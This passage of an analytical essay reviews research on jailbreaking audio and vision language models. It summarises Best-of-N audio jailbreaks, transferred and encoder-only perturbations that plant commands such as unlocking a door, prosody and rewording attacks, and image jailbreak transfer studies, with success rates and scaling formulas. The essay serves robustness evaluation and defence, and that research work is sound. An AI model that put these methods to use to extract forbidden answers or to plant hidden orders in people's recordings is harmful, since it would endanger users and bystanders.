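These rates are less comparable than they look because they exclude requests that succeed without an attack, which leaves smaller samples for some targets. The figures for SALMONN are all multiples of one third, so they are apparently based on three of the 50 requests, and those for Qwen-Audio are apparently based on eight. The figures for Qwen2-Audio are consistent with a sample of all 50, which would mean that it refused every request when no attack was used.

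Perturbations built on Qwen2-Audio itself worked on 90 percent of requests and in 83.6 percent of all tries, even though it looks like the safest model in the table from the outside. Adding a written reminder to respond responsibly lowered the 90 percent only to about 64. Yet the model seems to have refused every plain request, and three of the seven surrogates, including its predecessor Qwen-Audio, had no success against it. A tester with only those three surrogates would have recorded a success rate of zero.

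This is a real example of what the rotation argument describes. Almost no attacks from other models worked on this model, yet it had many vulnerabilities of its own. One example is enough to refute the claim that a model must be robust if attacks don't transfer to it.

It is less clear that geometry explains the weak transfer. In the rotation argument, attacks transfer equally well in both directions, because the angle between $w$ and $Qw$ is the same whichever model comes first. In the experiments, however, perturbations built on Qwen2-Audio worked on 8 to 67 percent of requests to the other models, far more often than perturbations built on those models worked on Qwen2-Audio. The private training data that Chen and colleagues suspect could be one reason. Qwen2-Audio may also refuse more firmly, so that a badly aimed perturbation can get a weaker model to comply but not Qwen2-Audio.

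If firmer refusals explain the weak transfer, the test did detect a real difference. Someone who could only reuse attacks built for other models would have had a harder time with Qwen2-Audio than with SALMONN. But the test didn't measure how well Qwen2-Audio would resist an attack designed for it.

### Attacking only the encoder

A closed product might use a published encoder, in which case an attacker would know that part of the system exactly. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tested this idea on Qwen2-Audio, which uses the encoder from Whisper, an open speech recogniser.

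They had a synthetic voice speak a command and recorded the vectors the encoder produced. They then searched for a single faint noise that would make the encoder produce nearly the same vectors when added to any recording of someone else talking. The search used the encoder's weights but not the language model's. They did this for three commands and tested each noise on 1,000 recordings from each of three speech collections that they had not used to build it.

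An attack succeeded if the model's transcript matched the command, with some allowance for the spelling of the wake phrase. The average success rates were 73 percent for a wake phrase, 93 percent for an order to unlock a door, and 92 percent for a sentence threatening to delete the user's data. Random noise of the same maximum strength never worked.

The method avoids the geometry problem because its target vectors are what the encoder produces for real speech. A language model trained to use that encoder should respond as if someone had spoken the command, however its connecting layer arranges the numbers. This also limits the attack, because a harmful request delivered this way should meet the same refusal as one spoken aloud. The method is therefore useful for planting an order in another person's recording, but offers little to someone who wants instructions for building a weapon. Ziv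 and colleagues conclude that safety measures in or after the language model are not enough against this kind of attack. That seems right for planted orders, but they didn't test harmful requests.

They also argue that the danger extends to proprietary systems that reuse open encoders. This is plausible, but they attacked only Qwen2-Audio, and they report transfer to new speakers and recordings, not to new models. If a company trains a public encoder further, its weights will also differ from the attacker's copy. The closest evidence is the drop in AudioHijack's success between Mistral's two models, which share an encoder but not a language model. That attack was tuned on the whole model, though, so it may have depended more on the language model than an encoder-only attack would.

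### What this leaves open about a closed model

Roughly 6 of 350 transferred recordings succeeded against Qwen2-Audio, compared with 45 of 50 attacks designed for it. GPT-4o-Audio did slightly better on transfer, with no successes from eight surrogates, but that difference is tiny next to the gap between Qwen2-Audio's two results. GPT-4o-Audio could therefore be similarly vulnerable to attacks designed for it, although the Qwen2-Audio case doesn't show that it is.

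Chen and colleagues attacked eight open models with full access, and their attacks succeeded on at least 46 percent of requests for every model. I therefore expect most speech models to have weak spots that someone with the weights could find, and I would want strong evidence before making an exception for a closed one. But these eight models are a poor match for a commercial product, because none had filters in these tests and few research models get as much safety training as OpenAI can give its own.

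An attack's failure to transfer could also become stronger evidence of robustness over time. Gupta and colleagues cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If that is right, attacks on internals should transfer better, and a transfer test would usually catch a vulnerable target. Their own measurements show little sign of this, since the directions they compared in separately developed language models were nearly unrelated, but those models had fewer than 15 billion parameters.

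A closed model could also have a serious weakness that outsiders can't exploit, at least until its weights leak or someone finds the weakness by sending the model enough inputs. Apart from the handful of transferred recordings, every successful attack on Qwen2-Audio described here came from researchers who had at least some of its weights. Chen and colleagues needed the whole model, tuned a perturbation for each request and set practically no limit on how loud it could be. Outsiders can't do the same to a closed model because they don't have its weights.

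## Do attacks that query the model directly refute the claim of robustness?

Direct-query attacks refute the claim for the model versions that researchers have attacked this way, if robustness means withstanding an attacker who can query the model repeatedly. The main counterexample is Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024. It doesn't use a surrogate model, so its success doesn't depend on the target sharing weaknesses with another model.

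### The same request, up to 7,200 times

Hughes and colleagues had people read aloud 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A program then sent the model randomly altered versions of each recording, changing features such as speed, pitch and background noise in ways meant to keep the words intelligible. The program stopped when a language model classified a reply as harmful or after 7,200 tries, and it did not use earlier failures to choose later alterations.

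The attack obtained harmful answers to 71 percent of the requests on both OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 59 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 87 percent on DiVA, an open model. The GPT-4o figure matters most here because GPT-4o Realtime powered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode at the time.

These models had looked robust in smaller tests. Hughes and colleagues had earlier tried changing one property of the recording at a time, and the best single change added only about 5 percentage points to the attack success rate. (Limits on API use meant that they ran GPT-4o on only 74 requests in those tests, so 5 points there is about four requests.)

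Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, found the same contrast with 246 requests in a synthetic voice:

| What the attacker did | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke the request plainly | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Made simple edits to the sound | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Ran Best-of-N with 600 variations per request | 65.4% | 97.6% |
| Reworded the request over 30 rounds and read it aloud | 91.1% | 95.1% |

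The last row is Kang and colleagues' query-based attack. A tester who stopped after the simple edits would have called both models fairly safe.

GPT-4o-Audio is also the model on which none of Chen and colleagues' perturbed harmful requests worked. OpenAI may have updated it between the two tests, and the sets of requests differ. Even so, GPT-4o-Audio appears to be a closed counterpart to Qwen2-Audio.

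### Why a model that nearly always refuses can still fail

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability $p$ each time, and the tries are independent. It refuses $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$P(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p = 0.1$ percent, the model refuses 999 times in 1,000, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $p$.

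| Chance per try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries | After 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 51% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 7% |

Safety training that cuts $p$ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes a single attempt ten times less likely to succeed, but it does almost nothing to stop an attacker who will try 7,200 times.

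Real requests don't share a single $p$, though. Hughes and colleagues tabulate how the attack success rate climbs for typed requests to GPT-4o: 49 percent after 100 tries, 74 percent after 1,000 and 89 percent after 10,000. A single $p$ that produced 89 percent after 10,000 tries would have produced about 2 percent after 100. Some requests must therefore be much easier than others, and the rate for $R$ requests is an average over their separate probabilities:

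$$S(n) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

The attack succeeds early on easy requests, leaving only harder ones for later tries, so the share of requests jailbroken rises quickly and then flattens. The number of tries needed varies very widely between requests. In Hughes and colleagues' runs, roughly as many requests were first jailbroken between the 10th and 100th tries as between the 100th and 1,000th.

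The subject of the request is part of the reason. Peng and colleagues found that, averaged over all their models and attacks, a request for a hateful political speech succeeded 18 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a fake news story designed to cause panic. Requests that take many tries on one model also tend to take many on others. For typed requests, Hughes and colleagues found that the rank correlations between models in the number of tries each request took were mostly 0.6 to 0.8.

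The averaged curve turns out to have a simple shape, which they describe with a power law:

$$-\ln S(N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

Here $S(N)$ is the attack success rate after $N$ tries, written as a fraction. The parameter $a$ sets where the curve starts, and $b$ sets how quickly it rises. The typed GPT-4o figures provide a check on the formula. Its left side falls from 0.71 at 100 tries to 0.12 at 10,000, which gives a $b$ of about 0.38. The predicted success rate at 1,000 tries is then 74.7 percent, and the measured rate was 74.4 percent.

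For audio, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the attack success rate at 7,200. The forecasts were off by 2.5 percentage points on average. A developer can therefore estimate what an attacker would achieve with many more tries without running them all. The forecasts tended to be too low for the more vulnerable models, partly because the method assumed that any request that had failed in the first 1,000 tries would always fail.

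Taken literally, the power law implies that the attack eventually succeeds on every request, since $S(N)$ approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The audio data can't establish that. If a request had a one-in-a-million chance of success per try, 7,200 tries would very probably all fail, just as they would for a request that the model will never answer.

### The successful recordings rarely work twice

Most of the successful recordings this search finds do not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues replayed each one to Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 times, the median recording worked again only about 2 percent of the time. The mean was 15 percent, so a minority worked fairly often, while many of the others had first succeeded largely by chance.

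Randomness in the model's replies explains only part of this, because resending the original recording unchanged is much less effective. After 500 tries, Best-of-N succeeded on three times as many requests as plain repetition on GPT-4o Realtime, and on nearly five times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The random changes seem to help mainly by producing more varied inputs on which the model might fail.

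Small alterations to a successful recording usually made it fail. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" lowered the average repeat rate from about 15 to 2.5 percent. Even regenerating the same variation, which produced a file that sounded identical but differed slightly numerically, lowered the rate to about 10 percent.

The variations didn't carry over between requests either. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 of them to every request, and none worked on more than 4 percent of the requests to either Gemini model. When they searched for a single combination that would work on many requests, the best one worked on 5 percent for Flash and 8 percent for Pro.

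Suppose someone plays a typical successful recording ten times to the model it has already broken. With a 2 percent chance of success each time, all ten tries fail about 82 percent of the time. A few failed replays on another model are therefore very weak evidence about that model.

### The models are from 2024

Best-of-N's targets are old, but two papers from 2026 found attacks that worked on closed models in newer experiments.

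*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, published in July 2026, kept the wording of 95 harmful requests fixed and had a synthetic voice speak each one in six ways, including panicked, angry and whispered. A request counted as successful if any of the six worked. GPT-4o's audio preview gave harmful answers to 15 of the 95, or 15.8 percent. The same requests succeeded 1.5 percent of the time when typed and 2.1 percent when spoken neutrally. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate was 21.2 percent, compared with 2.3 to 3.4 percent for the typed and neutral versions.

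That comparison overstates the effect of tone, because each request was tried six times with the different deliveries and only once with a control. If each neutral try on GPT-4o has a 2.1 percent chance of success, the formula above gives a success rate of at most 12 percent after six tries, and less if some requests are easier than others. With only 95 requests, chance could explain the remaining gap between 12 and 15.8 percent. Much of the effect on GPT-4o may therefore come from asking six times. The evidence for tone itself is much stronger on the open model Qwen2-Audio, where a single panicked delivery worked on 38 of the 95 requests and a single neutral one on 4.

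*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, January 2026) used a known written jailbreak that hides the request inside a layered story. On 520 requests to GPT-4o Realtime, the jailbreak succeeded 44 percent of the time when typed, about 48 percent when read in a neutral voice, and 54 to 58 percent when read in one of five persuasive styles, depending on the style.

The speaking style helps, but the attack succeeds mostly because of the story. When Yu and colleagues removed the story and spoke the harmful requests directly, GPT-4o Realtime complied with 1.0 percent of those spoken in a neutral voice and 1.6 percent of those spoken in an urgent one. They also combined the speaking styles with Kang and colleagues' method of rewording a request over 30 rounds. This succeeded on 91 to 96 percent of requests to GPT-4o Realtime, depending on the benchmark, and on 93 to 98 percent of requests to Gemini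 2.0 Flash.

These papers only partly answer the objection because they are newer than the models they attacked. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and Google introduced Gemini 2.0 that December. The direct search that He and colleagues ran on GPT-Audio is better evidence about a later model, though that attack also needs a typed question.

The formula gives some idea of how much a newer model would have to improve. If a developer made each try ten times less likely to succeed for every request, the attack success rate after 10,000 tries would be roughly what it used to be after 1,000. For typed requests to GPT-4o, that would lower the 10,000-try rate from 89 to 74 percent. A hundredfold improvement would still leave it at about 49 percent. A model could therefore be much safer than GPT-4o in ordinary use and still do badly against an attacker who makes thousands of tries.

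### Partial answers counted as successes

Hughes and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it gave the user relevant information, even if incomplete. They discarded replies of 50 words or fewer and say that most successful replies were comprehensive, but a reader who cares only about complete instructions could reasonably want a stricter test.

*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* includes a reimplementation of Best-of-N with about 7,000 variations per request. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three automatic judges classified the reply as harmful and the reply contained a minimum amount of substantive content. Under those rules, Best-of-N succeeded on 13.2 percent of requests to GPT-4o, compared with the 71 percent that Hughes and colleagues reported.

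The researchers attribute the gap to their stricter judging, but they also used different requests, a different GPT-4o endpoint and their own version of the attack. The 13.2 percent figure isn't a whole number of requests out of 95, and the paper doesn't give the underlying count.

Peng and colleagues' result of 65.4 percent, reached with far fewer tries, is much closer to the original. Their judge was a single language model that scored replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 4 or 5 as a success. But false alarms add up over many tries and inflate the attack's score. By the same formula as before, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 has a 45 percent chance of recording at least one false success in 600 harmless replies.

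Hughes and colleagues' human review guards against this. Peng and colleagues had people check only a sample of 180 replies, and the judge had wrongly flagged three of them. That is reassuring about the judge overall, but the sample covered twelve models and nine kinds of input, so it included very few Best-of-N replies from GPT-4o-Audio.

The true rate for GPT-4o therefore depends heavily on what counts as a harmful answer, and it could be anywhere from about one request in eight to about two in three. Even the lowest estimate is well above the 1.5 to 2.1 percent that the same strict judges recorded when the attacker asked once. This range matters a lot for estimating how much useful help an attacker would get, but much less for deciding whether the model is robust, since 13 percent is already a failure.

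### An API is not the consumer app

Hughes and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and the prosody researchers tested the closed models through developer APIs, so their tests didn't cover any system-level safeguards in ChatGPT or the Gemini app. A harmful reply from GPT-4o Realtime through the API doesn't prove that ChatGPT would have let a user hear it.

Peng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a filter might help. GPT-4o-Audio's attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and eight attacks, was 35.2 percent. Running the model's replies through Llama-Guard-3 reduced it to 21.2 percent, and Microsoft's Azure content filter reduced it to 25.6 percent. Across the twelve models, the Azure filter roughly doubled the average number of tries Best-of-N took per success, from 58 to 118.

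These filters lower $p$ in the formula without bringing it to zero, so the attack is slower and more expensive but still possible. OpenAI and Google could have much better filters than the two in this experiment, and they can inspect more than the text of a single reply, so the experiment doesn't settle what happens in their apps. On the other hand, the attackers didn't try to adapt to the filters.

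The objection is correct about ChatGPT, and these results refute the claim of robustness for a model served through an API. The finding still concerns a real product, because other companies build voice assistants on the same interfaces.

### Someone would notice thousands of tries

If each spoken request and reply takes ten seconds, 7,200 tries at one question take 20 hours. A provider with more than minimal monitoring would notice this. The tries would also be expensive, and Hughes and colleagues skipped some of their own experiments on GPT-4o Realtime because the API cost too much.

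Best-of-N on its own is an inefficient attack, however, and 7,200 was a ceiling. Several cheaper searches have done as well or better:

- Peng and colleagues had a language model write 40 persuasive versions of each request and read them aloud to GPT-4o-Audio. At least one version worked for 82.9 percent of requests.
- The rewording attack uses 30 rounds. Peng and colleagues got 91.1 percent on GPT-4o-Audio, and Yu and colleagues got 84 to 89 percent on GPT-4o Realtime before adding their speaking styles, both fairly close to Kang and colleagues' original result. All three groups relied on language models as judges.
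- Hughes and colleagues put a spoken jailbreak message in front of each request and then ran Best-of-N. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 31 tries matched what had previously taken 6,000, and on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 24 did.

The last figures don't count the search for the message, which ran for up to 30 rounds against four requests at a time, or at most 120 replies. But the attacker needs to run this search only once and can then reuse the message on every request.

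These lower-effort attacks mostly work by changing the words, so they resemble ordinary text jailbreaks more than attacks specific to sound. That makes them less interesting as audio research, but it doesn't help the defender.

Peng and colleagues regard attacks with success rates above 60 percent as impractical because they typically take at least 100 seconds per request. That makes sense for an attacker who has to act while someone else is talking to a smart speaker, but it seems wrong for a person alone with a harmful question, who would hardly mind waiting two minutes.

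None of these experiments tested whether a provider's monitoring would catch a 30-try search. Hughes and colleagues thank two people for access to OpenAI's voice API and engineering support, so OpenAI probably knew about that part of the work. Their results are evidence about how the model behaves over many tries, not about how long an unannounced attacker could keep going.

### What one success proves

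A claim of robustness within a threat model covers every input available to the attacker, so one verified success refutes it. A success is verified when a person, or a judge with a known, low error rate, has confirmed that the answer is forbidden. Hughes and colleagues' reviewed results meet that standard, so GPT-4o Realtime, as OpenAI served it through the API in late 2024, was not robust against an attacker allowed 7,200 tries per request.

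Each of those qualifications is necessary, because OpenAI could change the model without changing its name, and a different budget or a filter could give a different result. Peng and colleagues' figure of 3.3 percent would support a weaker claim from OpenAI, that GPT-4o-Audio refuses more than 95 percent of harmful requests when someone asks plainly and once. That property is worthwhile because most users ask once, but it is different from robustness to attack.

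One successful attack refutes the claim of robustness for the version and budget tested, but a long run of failures only limits how high the success rate is likely to be.

None of this makes transfer attacks more likely to improve. Best-of-N involves no transfer, and its recordings barely carry over from one request to the next on the same model. The 164 spoken jailbreak messages that Hughes and colleagues developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash did transfer somewhat to Gemini 1.5 Pro. They succeeded on an average of 33.8 percent of requests on Flash and 5.8 percent on Pro, where the best message reached 34 percent. But the two models come from the same company and generation, and the messages work through their wording. Computed perturbations could keep failing to transfer for years while direct searches keep succeeding.

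A successful attack on GPT-4o Realtime does not refute a claim about GPT-Live or a current Gemini voice model. Hughes and colleagues propose using successful attacks as training data, and a developer who did this at scale might produce a model that resists Best-of-N far better. The only way to find out is to run the search again on the new model.

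## Have earlier findings of poor transfer held up?

Only some earlier findings of poor transfer have held up. Research on images computed to fool models that accept pictures, and on recordings perturbed to fool speech recognisers, has a longer record of failed transfer than research on audio jailbreaks. In both fields, some researchers made attacks transfer where others had failed, mostly by pursuing an easier goal than a jailbreak or by using surrogates closely related to the target. None of the later results described below overturns the finding that most resembles a failed audio jailbreak.

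### Forty models and one image

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to build a single image that would make a model answer any harmful request typed beside it. They used more than 40 open vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, and made 18 of these themselves so that they could vary the image encoder and the language model.

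For $N$ harmful requests $q_n$ with wanted answers $y_n$, and $K$ surrogates, they searched for the image $x$ that minimises

$$L(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_k\left(y_n \mid q_n, x\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that surrogate $k$ gives the wanted answer. A low value means that the image inclines every surrogate toward every harmful answer. They then showed the image to other models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored each reply for being both harmful and useful to the person asking, so gibberish did not count as a success.

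The researchers built jailbreak images on each of 30 models, and the images always worked on the model they were built on. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Building an image on eight models at once didn't improve transfer. In each of three groups of eight, the image jailbroke every model in the group and none outside it.

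The models that withstood these images were not robust. With access to the weights, Schaeffer and colleagues could easily jailbreak every model they studied, and it took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained. This matches the Qwen2-Audio result, on a much larger scale.

The researchers wrote that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs [vision-language models] do not exist." They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they thought a different way of computing the images might have changed the findings significantly.

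### Near-copies of the target

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which transfer would work. They used models that began with the same image encoder, language model and random starting values in the connecting layer, but differed in one detail of their later training. The scores below come from Claude and are approximate.

| Target | Score with no attack | Score with the image |
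|---|---|---|
| The model the image was built on | 15–30% | 87.5% |
| A near-copy trained on additional data | 15% | 40–60% |
| The same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| A near-copy whose connecting layer was first trained alone | – | No transfer |

Even two more passes through the same data removed most of the image's effect. However, an image built on eight near-copies scored close to the maximum when tried on a ninth. Only the model in the last row withstood that attack. Its connecting layer had in effect started from a different place, which fits the importance Gupta and colleagues later gave that layer.

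They call these models "highly similar" and admit that they have no mathematical definition of the term, but in practice it meant near-copies with a common ancestor. An attacker has no near-copy of ChatGPT to work with, but might have one of a product that a company built by training an open model a little further. AudioHijack's researchers were in roughly that position with Mistral's models.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the group attacks failed to transfer because images give the search so much freedom that it can satisfy eight models at once without finding any weakness they share. The same reasoning applies to sound. A well-known text attack that did transfer to closed models chose about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which allows roughly $10^{100}$ strings. Their images allowed roughly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities. Jailbreaking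 eight models also took no more steps than jailbreaking one, which supports the conjecture.

Audio is much closer to images than to text in this respect. Ten seconds of 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples a second allows about $10^{770{,}000}$ different recordings. If the attacker could choose between only two values for each sample, there would still be about $10^{48{,}000}$. By this argument, restricting the kinds of change the search may make would help an audio attack more than adding surrogates.

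### An apparent counterexample

Also in 2024, Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that worked on models they hadn't been built for. Schaeffer and colleagues were unsure why the two results differed, but most of the explanations they suggested concern measurement. Niu and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it did not open with a stock refusal, so nonsense would count. They also did not report how often the same requests succeeded without the attack.

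That second omission may matter most. Niu and colleagues had illustrated transfer with a request for a fake news story about a politician. Schaeffer and colleagues sent the same request to the same target model without the picture and got a nearly identical reply. The success rate Niu and colleagues reported for that model, about 25 percent, was also close to what Schaeffer and colleagues usually saw with no attack.

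The fixed-phrase result on GPT-4o-Audio has a similar gap, because *AudioJailbreak* reports no success rate for the spoken instruction without the perturbation. This control is as necessary for showing transfer as it is for showing robustness.

### Misreading a picture is easier to arrange

In March 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates above 90 percent against OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. They slightly altered a photograph so that a closed model would describe it as if it were another photograph they had chosen in advance. This task differs from the one in the 2024 finding, so the result does not reverse that finding.

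They altered 100 pictures using three public image encoders. To judge each attempt, they had the closed model describe the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The table compares their method with four earlier ones on the same models.

| Closed model | Weakest earlier method | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues |
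|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 42% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 48% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 23% | 29% |

The threshold was generous. Under a stricter count, which compared each description with keywords people had assigned to the chosen picture, 54 percent of the GPT-4o descriptions matched at least half the keywords and 13 percent matched them all. The effect is still far too large to be an artefact of the judge, because the judge rarely found accidental matches for the weakest earlier methods.

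The table is the best evidence in either field that a null result can come from a weak attack. On these pictures, a tester who chose one of the three weaker methods would have recorded an attack success rate of 9 percent or less for GPT-4o and might have called the model robust, although it failed nearly every time against a better method.

Li and colleagues achieved this by examining the failures. The unsuccessful changes looked almost like uniform noise, and in roughly a fifth of the failed cases the closed model described the picture vaguely, as blurry or abstract. Those changes had affected the model's description without conveying anything specific. Li and colleagues' method instead put recognisable pieces of the chosen picture into the change, on the theory that models trained on different data all learn to pick out the main objects in a scene. Read-aloud jailbreaks also work across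 speech models partly because they carry a meaning that any competent model would recognise.

The attacks succeeded much less often on Claude than on the other models, at 29 percent for version 3.5 and 37 percent for version 3.7. Claude may be more robust, or its image encoder may be less like the three surrogates. The size of the allowed change also matters. When Li and colleagues halved the maximum change, the success rate fell from 95 to 82 percent on GPT-4o and from 29 to 5 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

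None of this made a model break its safety rules. If GPT-4o describes a photograph of a dog as a cake, it has made a mistake, but the request contained nothing it should have refused. Like Ziv and colleagues' attack on a speech model's encoder, the method is useful against a third party, such as a user who unknowingly uploads an altered picture, but offers little to someone who wants forbidden instructions.

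### Image jailbreaks since 2024

A more recent paper, *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026), does concern harmful answers. Its attack builds images without gradients by sending the target many slightly different pictures and comparing the results. Human reviewers judged the attack successful on 83 percent of 100 AdvBench requests for InstructBLIP, 73 percent for LLaVA and 60 percent for MiniGPT-4.

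All three are older open models. The search also relies on the probability that the target assigns to particular harmful text, and it could run the model up to 50,000 times. A consumer app does not reveal those probabilities, so an outsider could not run the attack there in this form.

Guan and colleagues also describe strong transfer between the three models, but their figures are peculiar. They measured how often a model produced toxic text when asked to continue snippets chosen to provoke it:

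| Image built on | Toxic replies from InstructBLIP | Toxic replies from LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA | 63.1% | 61.4% |

An image built on another model did as well as one built on the target itself. If the images exploited the details of each model, the target's own image should have done clearly better. One explanation is that almost any heavily distorted picture makes these models more likely to continue a toxic snippet. The comparison can't rule that out because it uses an unaltered picture, and an equally strong random change would have been a better control. The figures are also the best of four strengths of distortion for each pair of models, with the full results in an appendix.

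Toxic language is also a less specific goal than a useful answer to a harmful request. Gupta and colleagues had already listed generally toxic output among the goals for which image attacks do transfer, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention an earlier attack with the same effect.

So the 2024 finding still holds, within its original scope, after both later results. It concerned whether computed images transfer between open models that are not closely related, where success meant a useful answer to a harmful request. Li and colleagues tested a different goal, and Guan and colleagues used a different measure and tested only open models. Neither paper tested whether a computed image can make a closed model give a forbidden answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested no closed models either, so that question remains open on this evidence.

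### Speech recognisers and the same dispute

The argument about transfer is older in speech recognition, where attacks are also closer to audio jailbreaks because the attacker changes a recording. Attackers usually tried to make a recogniser transcribe a command that people nearby would not hear, such as an order to open a door.

*SoK*, a systematic review by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), reported that such attacks "almost universally fail to transfer", but the earlier studies it surveyed had done little testing of transfer. It lists ten attacks that optimise a perturbation directly and marks eight as not transferring. In all eight cases, the original researchers had not tested transfer but believed it would not work.

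Abdullah and colleagues trained copies of the same recogniser separately, with the same design, data, settings and random seed, and still found that attacks were extremely unlikely to transfer between them. They attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, which introduce small unpredictable differences that can lead each copy to draw its decision boundaries in different places.

Two copies of a model trained in the same way should be about equally easy to attack. If a recording built to attack one copy fails on the other, it fails because the copies differ in their details, and this does not make the second copy safer.

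This differs from the partial transfer between Schaeffer and colleagues' near-copies, probably because the near-copies inherited most of their weights from the same already trained encoder and language model, while the recognisers shared only a recipe. A case that Abdullah and colleagues treat as an exception fits this explanation. Perturbations built on Kaldi, an open recogniser, worked on a commercial one from the Chinese company iFlytek but failed on DeepSpeech, another open one. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek's product was a further-trained version of Kaldi.

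Some attacks on recognisers did transfer widely, including one that worked on 12 systems. They used ordinary signal processing to exploit the recogniser's first stage, where hand-written formulas turn sound into a compact description. Many recognisers use similar formulas, so they share the same weaknesses. But nobody had used this method to hide a chosen sentence in a recording that sounded clean to people.

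Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the *AudioJailbreak* team, rejected the main conclusion in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They reported that perturbations computed on DeepSpeech worked on commercial recognisers, including Microsoft's Bing service, without any knowledge of those systems' design or training data. They published the recordings so that others could check.

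In their view, earlier attacks failed because of "weak features of the target phrases". The altered recording fooled the recogniser it was built to fool, but contained too little of the intended sentence for a different recogniser to pick up. Li and colleagues later reached a very similar conclusion about images, and in both cases the remedy was to put more of the attacker's intended content into the perturbation. This may make the change easier to hear, since Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn that methods for improving transfer can enlarge the perturbation. That would matter to someone hiding a command in a song, but much less to someone alone with a voice assistant and asking it a harmful question.

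The two reviews contradict each other less than they seem to. Abdullah and colleagues claim that transfer is very unlikely, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues claim that it is feasible. A few successful recordings would establish the second claim without refuting the first as a statement about typical attacks. But Abdullah and colleagues also wrote that their result minimises the threat to real systems from existing white-box attacks, and that researchers should concentrate on defending against other kinds. If a determined attacker can get even a small number of recordings to transfer, that advice was premature. The two groups worked at about the same time, so the null result came into doubt without years of further progress.

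Chen, Zhang and colleagues also describe an intermediate approach, in which the attacker queries a commercial recogniser and trains a surrogate to imitate it. Attacks built on the surrogate alone transferred poorly, but they did better when the researchers combined it with a large open recogniser. The researchers note that speech systems are harder to imitate than image systems because they learn from much more data. A speech-native model would presumably be even harder to imitate, because it produces whole answers instead of transcripts.

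### Which history a closed voice model resembles

The claim that audio attacks are merely immature has two parts, and earlier findings support the first better than the second. The first is that transfer fails more because of the attacks than because of the targets. The evidence for this is strong, since transfer failed among 40 vision-language models that anyone with the weights could jailbreak, and among recognisers trained as copies of each other. The second is that better methods will soon make the attacks transfer. This happened with attacks that make models misread pictures and, in at least some cases, with planted commands. In the work above, image jailbreaks still transfer only among near-copies.

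A closed voice model could resemble either history, depending on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants the assistant to mishear a bystander's recording faces a problem like the ones that Li and colleagues and Chen, Zhang and colleagues solved, so a failed attempt of that kind should not reassure anyone for long. An attacker who wants a perturbation to override the model's refusals faces a problem like the one Schaeffer and colleagues studied. The zero success rate for perturbed harmful requests on GPT-4o-Audio is a result of this second kind. The image history suggests that the rate could stay at zero for some time, even if the model is not robust.

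The analogy between image and audio jailbreaks is weak, though, and the differences don't all make audio transfer more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would work for every request, whereas *AudioJailbreak* tuned a perturbation for each request, which is easier and ought to transfer more readily if anything does. But many of the image targets had little or no safety training, while OpenAI trains its voice models to refuse, so a perturbation that reached GPT-4o-Audio only partly intact would have more resistance to overcome than in most of the open image models.

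Transfer also depends on the closed model's design, which outsiders don't know. GPT-4o-Audio, unlike Schaeffer and colleagues' models, may have learned sound and text together from the start. If so, it could differ more internally from any open surrogate than their models differed from one another, which would make transfer harder. Training on so much speech could instead have given it features that all good speech models share, which would make transfer easier.

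## How does unfinished attack research bias the conclusion?

If a vulnerable model can withstand transferred recordings for years, one more failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's power, the chance that the test would have exposed a vulnerable model. Few researchers have measured the power of an audio transfer test, and the attacks these tests use are still changing quickly.

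### What one failure does to the odds

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let $R$ stand for "the closed model is robust", $V$ for "it is vulnerable" and $F$ for "the transferred attack fails". Then

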